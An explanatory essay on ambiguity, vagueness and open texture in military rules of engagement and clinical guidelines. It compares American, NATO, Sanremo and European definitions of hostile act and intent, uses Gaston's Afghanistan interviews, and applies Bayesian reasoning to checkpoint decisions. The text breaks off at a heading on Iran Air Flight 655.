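# Imprecise terms in rules of engagement and medical guidelines, and what they mean for autonomous systems

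## What these rules and guidelines are, and the ways a term can be imprecise

Rules of engagement are orders that tell a military force when, where and how it may use force. Clinical practice guidelines are published recommendations on how to treat patients with a given condition. Both depend on terms such as "hostile act" and "proportionate", which soldiers and clinicians apply easily in most cases but argue about in the rest. These arguments matter more in practice as armed forces and health services consider handing some of these decisions to autonomous systems, which are machines that select and carry out actions without further human instruction.

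*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews to examine how American, French, German and British forces understood self-defence in Afghanistan. A French commander who served in the east of the country described a convoy leaving its base while a shepherd nearby talks on a phone. The commander assumed the man was reporting the convoy's position, and called this "a clear hostile act". He still would not have ordered his troops to shoot, though he thought many other international forces in the country would have fired.

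A medical example is a frail woman in her late eighties with an aneurysm, a swelling in the main artery of the abdomen that may burst and kill her. Surgery to repair it may give her several more years, but she may also die during the operation, or survive and never live at home again. Her doctors want to offer only proportionate treatment, meaning treatment whose burdens and risks are acceptable given its benefit to her. Everyone involved can accept that definition and still not know whether to operate.

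### Who writes them and whom they bind

Defence ministries and military headquarters write rules of engagement, usually with legal advisers, and commanders adapt them to a mission. Soldiers often carry a summary on a card. Some states treat the rules as binding commands and others as guidance. Gaston describes them as a compilation of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), domestic law, and policy or tactical considerations. Rules of engagement cannot make an attack lawful if humanitarian law forbids it, but a commander may forbid attacks that the law would allow and may change the permissions during a campaign. Gaston reproduces a British training presentation that records one such change. Two numbered rules allowed troops to attack people who showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act short of an actual or imminent attack. From May 2009 the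 task force commander in Helmand made both rules standing, so units no longer had to apply to headquarters each time.

Humanitarian law contains no provision on self-defence, yet most of the soldiers Gaston interviewed said that when they fired in Afghanistan, they did so in self-defence or against a perceived threat. To fill this gap, France, Germany and Britain apply their own criminal law to a soldier who fires in self-defence, while the United States derives the soldier's right from the state's right to defend itself.

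Medical societies, national agencies and the World Health Organization write clinical guidelines. A panel of clinicians and research specialists, often with patients among them, reviews the evidence on a condition and agrees on recommendations. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does this for the National Health Service. Guidelines are generally advisory, so the clinician remains responsible for the decision and may depart from a recommendation when the patient's circumstances or wishes give a reason to. A court hearing a negligence claim may still treat a guideline as evidence of what competent care would have been. Patients can also refuse an operation or accept its risk, which gives them a part in the decision that no one on a battlefield has.

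### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and open texture

People call a term "vague" when any of several things is wrong with it, and the remedies differ.

An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings. All four of the states that Gaston studied allow self-defence against an "imminent" threat, but most European forces take imminent to mean immediate, and American forces do not. An American and a German officer can therefore agree about what a man is doing and disagree about whether he poses an imminent threat. In medicine, *Vagueness in Medicine* (Hofmann, 2021) distinguishes disease, a condition that health professionals consider harmful, from illness, a person's own experience of such a condition. When a doctor reports finding no disease, the patient may think the doctor does not believe the symptoms are real. Speakers who notice an ambiguity can remove it by saying which meaning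 they intend.

A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a man of 180 cm, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. It models "tall" as having a cut-off that varies. If the cut-off follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability that a man counts as tall is 50% at 180 cm, about 84% at 185 cm and about 16% at 175 cm. Driving "too close" to a convoy is vague in the same way, and so is high blood pressure, which Hofmann points out has no natural cut-off. A drafter can remove the vagueness by choosing a number, but the rule will then treat nearly identical cases on either side of that number differently.

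A term is underspecified when it leaves out something a person needs in order to act on it, even if the wording is otherwise clear. An order that permits soldiers to defend their unit does not specify how far the unit extends for a pilot. Gaston found that for American aircraft, the unit could include any American or designated partner forces across a large area of operations. In medicine, the US National Cancer Institute's definition of cancer, quoted by Hofmann, refers to abnormal cells that "can invade nearby tissues". Hofmann treats this as vagueness, but part of the problem is that the definition does not specify how likely the cells must be to invade, or within what period. Some abnormal cells in the milk ducts of the breast may never spread, and doctors have disagreed about whether to call the condition a carcinoma.

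Open texture is the possibility that a term that has been clear so far will turn out to be unclear in a case nobody foresaw. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that in Afghanistan in 2002, the only sign of hostile intent to look for was a man with a weapon. Some years later, it might be a person with a phone calling in mortar fire, or a driver at the gate. The lawyer said the definition had not changed. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives a medical example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Nobody had reason to think the word "mother" was unclear until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to raise the child. In such a case, if a hospital form requires the mother's consent, it is unclear which woman must give it.

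### Open texture in Waismann and Hart

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 essay. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) describes the term as a loose translation of his German expression, *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. He was arguing against a crude form of verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would confirm it. In the passages that Shapiro and Roberts quote, he imagines checking the statement that there is a cat next door. He looks in and sees a cat, and he could also stroke it and make it purr. He then asks what he should say if the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and people's past use of the word doesn't settle which. He makes the same point about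 gold, which chemists of the time could identify by its spectrum. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new sort of radiation.

Shapiro and Roberts say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." A drafter can write rules for known borderline cases, but not for cases that nobody has thought of. However, Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* opens with a quotation that counts open texture among several forms of vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether it is one.

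Two objections concern how widely the idea applies. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. In the cat example, the observer might be unsure what the animal will do next or unsure what to call it. The exact definition above avoids this difficulty by assuming that all the non-linguistic facts are known. The other objection comes from philosophers who hold that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", refer to whatever underlying structure science discovers, so future research will settle the strange cases. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view. It offers little help here because people apply "hostile" and "proportionate" according to human purposes, not an underlying structure that science could discover.

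The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) applied the idea of open texture to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of its features. Principles of interpretation reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting. The official must therefore decide whether the new case sufficiently resembles the plain one in the relevant respects. Hart calls this decision "in effect a choice", though not necessarily an arbitrary one.

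Thornton asks whether law has an open texture of its own, beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart gives a reason to think it does. He argues that even with a better language, rule-makers would have two handicaps, which he calls relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they missed. For example, the people who banned vehicles chose quiet over motor-cars, but never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When such a case arises, an official has to weigh the two, and in doing so settles both the aim of the rule and the meaning of "vehicle" within it.

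One can try to avoid such choices by picking a few features of the plain case and treating anything that has them as covered. Hart calls this attitude formalism. It makes rules more predictable, but it means deciding future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they involve.

His account assumes that the plain cases are safe. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked that assumption by imagining local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is much less certain that the rule covers it. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller accepted the idea of a doubtful fringe but rejected the idea that language alone fixes a clear core. The same problem can arise at a checkpoint. American guidance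 gives trying to enter a perimeter with a weapon as an example of hostile intent, and a villager who walks up to the gate to hand in an old rifle fits that wording. A soldier who holds fire has considered the rule's purpose as well as its language.

### Vagueness in medicine

Hofmann uses a broader notion of vagueness than the one defined above and finds five kinds in medicine. Medicine has unclear borders with biology, chemistry and, more recently, machine learning. Its subject matter, such as pain and suffering, comes in degrees. Its concepts, especially "disease", have borderline cases. Its knowledge is uncertain. Finally, many of its apparent facts contain value judgements. For example, the cut-off for a positive test depends on how bad one thinks it is to alarm a healthy person compared with missing a sick one.

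Lack of knowledge is the doubtful item on the list. A surgeon who does not know the death rate for an operation lacks information, but the words may be perfectly precise. Hofmann acknowledges that some philosophers hesitate to call this vagueness. The same article distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases, a related distinction that is more useful for sorting cases. A better test could settle a relative borderline case, where the concept may be clear but the means of applying it are incomplete, while no amount of research or conceptual analysis would settle an absolute one.

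### Rules and standards

Drafters often have to choose between a rule and a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, leaves someone to decide its content in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. He treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be a single number or a table of forty, and a standard can ask for one consideration or ten.

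A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because the drafter has to find out in advance what the right answer is. A standard usually takes more work to apply, because each person who uses it, and each court that reviews them, has to work the answer out again. If a rule takes *W* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours each time someone applies it, the rule saves time overall once the number of cases, *n*, is large enough that *n* × *s* > *W*. A blood pressure threshold that takes 1,000 extra hours to establish and saves six minutes per patient breaks even after 10,000 patients. The same effort would make little sense for a situation as rare as a woman shining a light at soldiers breaking into her house at night, one of the disputed situations in Gaston's study.

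Rules and standards also lead to different errors. A rule covers some cases it should exclude and excludes some it should cover, and the error is the same each time such a case recurs. Under a standard, errors vary with the person judging. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires, which favours rules for anyone who must act in seconds.

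By Hart's test, a rule is safe only when one easily identified feature nearly always outweighs everything that comes with it. Killing meets this test, so the law can forbid it and list a few exceptions. Negligence law requires reasonable care and leaves courts to decide later what that was, because taking care has no such feature. Hart observes that drivers should stop, look and listen at a crossing, and that they lose little by it unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. An American commander described to Gaston almost the same exception at Afghan checkpoints. Soldiers following their rules of engagement fired on a speeding car that they took for an attack, but it was carrying a pregnant woman to hospital.

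Drafters can also compromise. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, finds dangers both in rules and in their absence, and suggests, among other things, that officials and citizens should have legitimate ways to soften rigid rules. A clinical guideline with a numerical threshold works roughly like this, because the clinician may depart from the number and record why. Hart describes another compromise, in which a legislature requires a "safe system" of work and leaves a specialist body to define that for each industry.

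### Why drafters leave terms imprecise on purpose

Some imprecision is careless, but much of it is deliberate. The most general reason, which comes from Hart's argument, is that a drafter who expects unforeseen cases may prefer to leave a question to someone who will know the facts when a case arises.

Doctors often have to treat patients for whom there is little evidence. Hofmann separates risk, where doctors know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from fundamental uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Doctors know that the woman with the aneurysm may die in surgery, but if few patients as frail as she is have taken part in trials, they may not know how likely that is. A guideline panel without those probabilities would have to make up any exact threshold it set.

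Imprecise words also help people agree. A coalition that defined "imminent" in the American way would have asked European soldiers to act outside their own countries' self-defence law, and the European definition would have narrowed what American soldiers regard as an inherent right. If the word is left undefined, each contingent can accept it and read it in its own way. Drafters probably intend this, though that is an inference from the legal differences. Guideline panels face a milder version of the problem, and members who read the same trials differently can all accept a recommendation to "consider" a treatment.

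Armed forces have a further reason to avoid bright lines, since an adversary can exploit them. A human rights investigator who had worked in the Central African Republic told Gaston that armed gangs knew how little the French troops' rules allowed them to do, and taunted the soldiers by throwing pieces of their victims' flesh at them. This is one witness's account, but the mechanism is plausible. Secrecy helps somewhat, and NATO restricts its manual on rules of engagement to member and partner states, but an opponent can learn a good deal about a rule by watching soldiers. Clinical guidelines face no such adversary, but people can still take advantage of a medical threshold. Hofmann says that those who set cut-offs may have profit in mind as well as benefit.

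Deliberate imprecision creates problems for other people. Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that shootings justified as self-defence were harder to investigate, partly because the standards were ambiguous and partly because investigators deferred to what the soldier had perceived. Unclear terms can therefore loosen restraint in some armies, although the same uncertainty made many European soldiers more cautious because they feared prosecution at home.

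### Doubt about facts, about meaning and about values

People who disagree over whether to fire or to operate may be unsure about the facts, the meaning of a term, or how to weigh the values at stake.

A man digging by an Afghan road may be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. A man on a phone may be directing an attack or, in Gaston's example, calling his mother. These are doubts about facts, and a better camera or another ten minutes of watching might remove them. In medicine, the same kind of doubt can be harder to remove. Hofmann notes that even when doctors know that one patient in ten dies in a given operation, they do not know what will happen to a particular patient.

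People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what a term means. Two officers may both believe that a man is reporting a convoy's route to people who will attack it in an hour, but disagree about whether the threat is "imminent". Two doctors may accept the same figures but disagree about whether an operation is "high risk", because one is thinking of death within thirty days and the other of losing the ability to live at home. Defining the two terms would settle these disagreements.

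The French commander was confident of what the shepherd was doing and of what to call it, and he still asked, "But can you just kill the guy?" He was unsure how much danger soldiers should accept before they take a life. Better information does not remove this kind of doubt, as a short calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the man is helping an attack, *M* the harm of holding fire if he is, and *E* the harm of shooting him if he is not. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm fires when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, that is, when *p* exceeds *E* / (*E* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. It drops to 10% if a missed attack is nine times as bad as a wrongful killing, and rises to 90% if the wrongful killing is nine times as bad. Observation can improve the estimate of *p* but cannot determine the ratio of *E* to *M*. The formula also leaves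 out a good deal, including whether one may kill a person for making a phone call even when *p* is 100%.

In practice, doubts about meaning are hard to separate from doubts about values. Hofmann uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's notion of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates a thing, and argues that nobody can work out what counts as a disease from the descriptive part alone. "Hostile" and "proportionate" appear to be thick concepts too. Calling the shepherd's phone call a hostile act partly reports what he did and partly puts him among the people soldiers may shoot. Similarly, when Hart's official in the park decides how much quiet to give up for the child, the official is also deciding what "vehicle" means.

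We can still separate the sources of a particular disagreement by asking what would resolve it. If the surgeon and the patient's daughter disagree because they have heard different survival figures, they need the right figure. If they agree on the figure and on what "benefit" means, but the daughter still thinks a year at home is not worth a one-in-ten chance of dying in hospital, more data will not resolve the disagreement. If the patient is able to decide, her answer about what the year is worth to her settles whether the operation may go ahead, but nobody can ask the shepherd the equivalent question.

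## How armed forces define a hostile act and hostile intent

Armies define "hostile act" and "hostile intent" differently and attach different permissions to them. The French commander in Gaston's study called the shepherd's phone call "a clear hostile act". Under the American definition a phone call is probably not a hostile act, but an American soldier might still have had authority to shoot the shepherd for showing hostile intent.

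### The American definitions

The US Standing Rules of Engagement apply to American forces abroad in peace and in war. The version described here dates from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy after a freedom of information request, and the US Army's *Rules of Engagement*, in the Operational Law Handbook (2020), still treated it as current. Its central definitions are unclassified:

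- A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other designated persons or property. It includes "force used directly to preclude or impede" the mission or duties of American forces.
- Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people or property. It includes "the threat of force to preclude or impede" the mission or duties.
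- Whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", and people at any level of command may make the judgement. "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

The unclassified text does not define "force". A rifle shot is plainly force, but an intrusion into a military computer may not be. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide for any country's armed forces, says that a computer operation can be a hostile act, depending on its severity, immediacy, directness and effects.

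An order specifies who counts as "designated". Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise American troops to defend foreign forces or foreign civilians, so a soldier needs to check the order to find out whether the definition covers the Afghan police.

Both definitions include clauses about the mission, so their scope depends on what the mission is. If the mission is to deliver food, villagers who drag a civilian driver out of a food lorry have used force to impede it, even though they have not attacked American forces. The second half of the definition of hostile intent also omits the word "imminent". Read literally, it counts a threat to obstruct the mission by force next month as hostile intent today. The drafters may not have meant this, but the unclassified definitions don't rule it out.

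"Threat" can mean a declaration, such as a man shouting that he will shoot when his gun is empty, or a danger, such as a man silently taking aim. The rules allow self-defence against "demonstrated" hostile intent, so soldiers must infer a person's intent from what they can observe. The sections on sea and air operations direct commanders to use their best judgement and include the warning that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The department withheld most of the examples that follow.

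### What "imminent" leaves open

The paragraph on imminence specifies who may decide that force is imminent and on what information, but not how likely the force must be or how soon it must come. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) objects that the rules explain the term only by stating what it does not necessarily mean, and that they set no outer time limit. The clinic also found this approach broader than the one in earlier American rules and the one in NATO's.

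Eric Montalvo, a US military lawyer whose work Gaston summarises, says the 2005 revision dropped immediacy. Montalvo links the change to the 2002 National Security Strategy, in which the Bush administration claimed a right to act before it knew when or where an enemy would strike. Gaston explains that this doctrine about states came to apply to individual soldiers because the United States treats a soldier's right of self-defence as part of its own.

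Once "imminent" no longer means immediate, it can mean at least two other things: that an attack is likely and will come fairly soon, or that this is the last chance to stop an attack, even one that would come much later. An American military lawyer described men carrying what looked like weapons across the Afghan-Pakistani border at a known transfer point, with no troops nearby. The lawyer said some commanders would regard this as the last or only opportunity to remove the threat, and would justify killing the men as self-defence. Under this second meaning, imminence depends much more on how long the defender will be able to act than on when the attack would come.

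John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, defended a flexible standard in a 2011 speech. He argued that terrorist groups do not wear uniforms or mass troops at a border and can strike with little notice, so a state that waits for the traditional signs may wait too long. This argument is stronger for governments than for soldiers on patrol, because a government may have weeks of intelligence about a plot, while a soldier who fires earlier usually fires on less evidence. Both Gaston and the Harvard clinic link broad readings of hostile intent to civilian deaths.

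Some American officers also question the basis of the self-defence rules. Colonel Gary Corn argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the rules are wrongly constructed and that service members use force as agents of the state, not as independent actors.

### Self-defence, mission and status

American unit commanders have both a right and an obligation to act in self-defence in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Limits that higher authorities place on force used to accomplish a mission do not apply to self-defence, although a unit commander may restrict self-defence by individual members of the unit. The Operational Law Handbook warns military lawyers that the line between self-defence and accomplishing the mission is not always clear.

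American troops do not always need these definitions. If the proper authority has declared a group hostile, troops may attack its members for belonging to it, whatever those members are doing, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. A shepherd whom soldiers had identified as a member of such a group would be a target whether or not he had his phone.

### NATO usage and the Sanremo handbook

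The British training presentation that Gaston reproduces also defines a hostile act for troops in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. People commit one if they carry out or "directly contribute to any intentional act causing serious prejudice or serious danger" to the international forces. Such acts fall short of an imminent attack and include laying mines on a likely route and breaching the perimeter of a camp. Gaston also quotes a NATO description of hostile intent as an "intention to inflict damage".

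The American definition of a hostile act begins with an attack, while NATO's covers conduct that falls short of one. The two definitions therefore barely overlap, which makes the phrase ambiguous as well as vague.

European law already allows soldiers to defend themselves against actual and immediate attacks, so NATO's rules on hostile acts and hostile intent cover the less direct threats that remain. A German military lawyer told Gaston that hostile intent "is the basis for offensive targeting" and "not a self-defense posture". The difference matters because offensive force requires an armed conflict and permission from commanders, who can withdraw it.

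The Sanremo handbook is closer to the American text but defines some terms more narrowly. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American armed forces. Its glossary defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, with no clause about impeding the mission. Its guidance on hostile intent requires both capability and intention, so a boy who points a toy rifle and wishes he could fire it does not show hostile intent. Soldiers must also reasonably believe that an attack is imminent, and may use force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or would not be enough.

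However, Cole and colleagues do not define "imminent". They list signs that may show hostile intent, including "passing targeting information", but add that no checklist is conclusive. They acknowledge that some countries connect hostile acts and hostile intent with the mission rather than with self-defence. The handbook has no official standing with any government, and was meant more to get countries to tell one another about such differences than to remove them.

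### Where four armies drew the line in Afghanistan

Gaston conducted interviews in 2012, as part of a project by the Harvard clinic, and between 2014 and 2016. The interviewees included soldiers, commanders and military lawyers from the four countries, along with journalists and United Nations investigators who had watched them at work. Gaston typically asked the military interviewees about five situations: firing before the other side does, and firing at a man who has just shot at them and dropped his weapon, someone who merely carries a heavy weapon, someone who seems to be burying a bomb, or someone who seems to be reporting on troop movements.

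| Country | Legal basis of a soldier's self-defence | "Imminent" in self-defence | Could troops fire at a suspected spotter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The state's right to defend itself | Need not be immediate | Yes, in self-defence, if behaviour or intelligence showed an imminent threat |
| United Kingdom | Common law and statute, including an honest belief that force is necessary | Under way or about to happen | Yes before mid-2007 and for part of 2009, under the hostile-intent rules; otherwise generally no |
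| France | Criminal code | Almost simultaneous with the response | Not without specific authorisation |
| Germany | Criminal code | Immediate | Generally no, even after Germany relaxed its rules in 2009 |

In theory, American troops could fire in all five situations if the threat was clear, though most agreed that carrying a weapon was not enough by itself. American and German practice differed most on distant threats. A senior German commander described a known bomb-maker working in a remote place, where poor roads would keep the bomb from reaching troops for several days. The commander said Americans would consider the man a lawful target but Germans would not. Another German commander thought the hostile-intent rules allowed a strike on a distant bomb-maker, but only if he could threaten troops "in the next few hours or even days". Neither army had a written time limit, but officers seem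 to have had a rough one in mind.

In the British case, the definition of a hostile act or hostile intent was separate from the permission to act on it. British self-defence law did not change, but in July 2007, after heavy fighting and civilian deaths in Helmand, Britain put its troops under rules designed for peacekeeping, which largely confined them to self-defence. Soldiers who served before the change generally told Gaston that they could have fired in most of the five situations. Those who served after it said they could not have fired in any, except during a short period in 2009. One recalled three men walking in front of his unit with a rifle, a radio and a mortar. The unit asked for permission to fire, and headquarters refused.

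French soldiers held back even when their rules allowed them to fire. Until 2005, a French soldier who fired under NATO's hostile-intent rule risked prosecution at home, because the shooting fell outside self-defence in French criminal law. Parliament then protected soldiers who acted within their rules of engagement, within international law and as the mission required. French troops in Afghanistan still looked for an immediate threat before firing on hostile intent, and usually asked a commander first. A military lawyer attributed this more to training and custom than to law.

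Germany did not consider itself in an armed conflict in Afghanistan until 2010, and before mid-2009 its troops could use force only in self-defence. After the rules changed, about half of the German soldiers Gaston interviewed thought they could shoot the man who had dropped his weapon. None of the French soldiers thought so, and neither did the British soldiers who had served after 2007.

These answers are good evidence of how soldiers understood their rules, but weaker evidence of what each army did. The interviewees were not a random sample, many of the written rules remain secret, and several people stressed that the right answer could change from one day to the next. Gaston's agreement with the Harvard clinic is also weaker support because the two projects were not entirely separate.

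### Direct participation in hostilities

Soldiers may also have a ground other than self-defence for shooting the shepherd. International humanitarian law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The treaties do not say exactly which acts count as direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts on the question from 2003 to 2008, and its Assembly adopted the result, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The experts took part in a personal capacity, and the guidance does not bind states.

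The ICRC counts an act as taking part in hostilities only if it meets three criteria: a threshold of harm, direct causation and a belligerent nexus. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains them in plain terms. First, the act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or property. Second, it must cause that harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. Third, it must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense. A shepherd whose flock blocks the road may badly delay a convoy, but he has not taken part in hostilities if his act does not meet the third criterion.

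The criteria concern how directly an act leads to harm and do not require the harm to be imminent. Hostile intent concerns how soon the harm will come, so the two tests can give opposite answers. If a civilian builds a bomb for someone else to plant in an attack that nobody has yet planned, the harm is more than one step away, so the civilian appears to keep protection from attack. But an American commander who believed this was the last chance to stop the bomb might call the threat imminent and fire in self-defence.

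*Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) states the main military objection, that the guidance gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and counts too few acts as direct participation. The bomb-maker example shows why this objection appeals to soldiers, since attacking him may be their best chance to prevent the explosion. But a looser causal test would be hard to limit, because mechanics and cooks also contribute to later attacks. A rule that covered everyone who helped would leave few civilians protected in a long war.

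Another dispute is over how long a person loses protection. Someone who farms by day and lays mines at night could become a protected civilian again each morning, which looks to a patrol like a rule that is easy to abuse. The ICRC reduces the problem by distinguishing members of organised armed groups from civilians, but the problem remains for people who fight only occasionally.

How this test relates to self-defence is also unsettled. The US law of war manual treats self-defence as an independent justification that often applies alongside humanitarian law. When Gaston wrote, France, Germany and Britain had not made their positions clear. Gaston worries that a broad idea of self-defence lets soldiers shoot people who have not taken a direct part in hostilities.

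### The shepherd under each definition

Suppose the shepherd belongs to no declared hostile force and his phone cannot itself set off a bomb. He may be calling his mother, guiding fighters who will attack the convoy in two minutes, helping to arrange a specific ambush for tomorrow, or reporting every convoy to an armed group that has no specific attack in mind. The table applies each definition as if the soldiers knew which of these was true. The row on European self-defence also draws on Gaston's interviews.

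| Definition | Calling his mother | Attack in two minutes | Ambush tomorrow | No particular attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hostile act | No | Probably not, as he uses no force | Probably not | No |
| American hostile intent | No | Yes | Unclear: is it "imminent"? | Probably not |
| NATO hostile act, in the British training text | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear: does he "directly contribute"? |
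| Sanremo hostile intent | No | Probably | Unclear: is it "imminent"? | Probably not |
| European self-defence | No | Doubtful, as others will attack | No | No |
| Direct participation in hostilities | No | Yes | Probably, if his report is integral to the ambush | Probably not |

Differences along a row come from the facts. A man calling his mother meets none of the definitions, but the soldiers cannot hear the call. Intercepting and translating it would often settle the matter. American units had more interception equipment than most, while German soldiers said they lacked it, so the two armies might have disagreed less if both had been listening to the same call. The American rules also refer to the facts known at the time, so a soldier who kills a man he has good reason to think is directing an attack may have complied with them, even if the man was calling his mother.

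Differences down a column come from the texts. If everyone knows that the ambush is set for tomorrow, an intercept adds nothing, but the answers still differ. Under the American rules, the answer depends on how broadly "imminent" is read. Under European self-defence law, it is plainly no. Under the test of direct participation, it depends on the man's part in the ambush, regardless of when the ambush will happen. An American military lawyer told Gaston that a spotter is a lawful target when relaying a position to someone who would "pull the trigger", but not when merely collecting information. That distinguishes the attack in two minutes from the general reporting, but doesn't settle the case of tomorrow's ambush.

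The French commander's description of the call as a hostile act fits the NATO wording well. An American might agree with him about everything the shepherd had done but call it hostile intent, and the two might not both have permission to fire. In 2009, during a period when British troops could again act on hostile intent, one unit noticed that a man on a hill was on the phone whenever the unit came under attack and disappeared when the firing died down. The unit got permission, and a sniper shot him. British soldiers told Gaston that under the restrictions in force for most of the years after 2007, they would never have received permission to shoot an unarmed man like him.

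## How a hostile act is recognised in practice, and how the judgement fails

Soldiers can apply a definition of hostile intent only to what they believe is happening, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Their beliefs depend on what they notice, what they expect and how long they have to look.

### From detection to decision

Recognising a threat usually takes six steps: detecting something, identifying it, interpreting its behaviour, inferring intent, giving a warning and deciding whether to fire. People may go through these steps in seconds and return to earlier ones, but each step uses different information and can fail in a different way.

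Detection depends on sensors and on where people are looking. A cruiser that reduces its radar coverage so that a helicopter can land may pick up an aircraft late. Ships' crews use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) to identify the aircraft they detect. The system sends a radio query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the code it returns. Soldiers on foot rely on clothing, weapons and local knowledge. These helped less in Afghanistan and Iraq, where fighters wore civilian clothes and civilians also carried guns.

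Observers then look at behaviour, such as speed, direction or digging by a road. They may misjudge the behaviour, or see it correctly but be wrong about what is normal. A British journalist told Gaston about American soldiers in Helmand who saw a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans often carry water or petrol in such cans, but bomb-makers use them too. The soldiers shot him on sight, and he turned out to have no weapon or bomb-making materials.

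To infer intent, soldiers also consider recent attacks, intelligence warnings and what they know of local habits. They can then test the inference with a warning. American troops learned a sequence called the five Ss: shout, shock (with a dazzling laser or a spotlight), show a weapon, take a split second to reassess, and shoot. This sequence was meant to help soldiers find out whether there was a threat, whereas an earlier version was a way of increasing force against a threat they had already identified.

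A warning is a useful test only if innocent people respond to it differently from attackers. An army lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that soldiers assume a driver who keeps speeding has seen the warning shot, knows the rules and is deliberately breaking them. Other interviewees described drivers who had faulty brakes or the radio on, were using a phone, were drunk or were not wearing their glasses.

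The last step combines the estimate of the threat with the rules, the harm on each side and the time left. Sometimes a distant commander must also agree, and that commander may know only what the unit has reported.

### Why the same behaviour can justify different judgements

Suppose that 95% of attackers and 5% of other drivers approach a checkpoint without slowing. The chance that a driver who doesn't slow is an attacker depends on what share of all drivers are attackers, so it can be low even when it seems close to certain.

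If 95% of attackers and 5% of other drivers fail to slow, the chance that a car that fails to slow is an attacker's depends on how common attackers are. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an attacker's, then 100,000 vehicles include 100 attackers, of whom 95 fail to slow, and 99,900 other drivers, of whom 4,995 fail to slow. The chance is therefore 95 / (95 + 4,995), or about 2%. If one vehicle in ten is an attacker's, 9,500 attackers and 4,500 other drivers fail to slow, and the chance is about 68%.

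Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Let *A* mean that the driver is an attacker and *C* that the cue is present:

P(*A* | *C*) = P(*C* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*C* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*C* | not *A*) P(not *A*)]

The cue multiplies the prior odds by 95 / 5, or 19, in both places, but those odds are 1 to 999 in the first and 1 to 9 in the second. A soldier who thinks a missed attack and a wrongful killing are equally bad, and so needs a probability above 50% to fire, should hold fire in the first but may fire in the second. Firing in the first would be justified only if a missed attack were about 53 times as bad as a wrongful killing.

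A second cue of the same strength would raise the probability from 2% to about 27%, but only if the two cues were independent. A driver who misses the warning sign because of poor eyesight will probably miss the hand signals too, so missing both is little more evidence of hostility than missing one. Some cues are almost no evidence even on their own. Running away when armed men break into a house at night is one example, because a frightened farmer may run as well as a fighter.

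Soldiers rarely know these percentages. One American officer told the Harvard clinic that "nine times out of ten", people who came close enough to trigger the warning procedure just weren't paying attention. This is an impression from memory, but it suggests that most of the people he stopped were harmless even after the first cue. A British soldier told Gaston about an area of Iraq with 50 roadside bombs a week. Someone watching troops while talking on a phone gives more reason for suspicion there than in a quiet town, but troops who have just been attacked may also overestimate the danger.

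### Iran Air Flight 655

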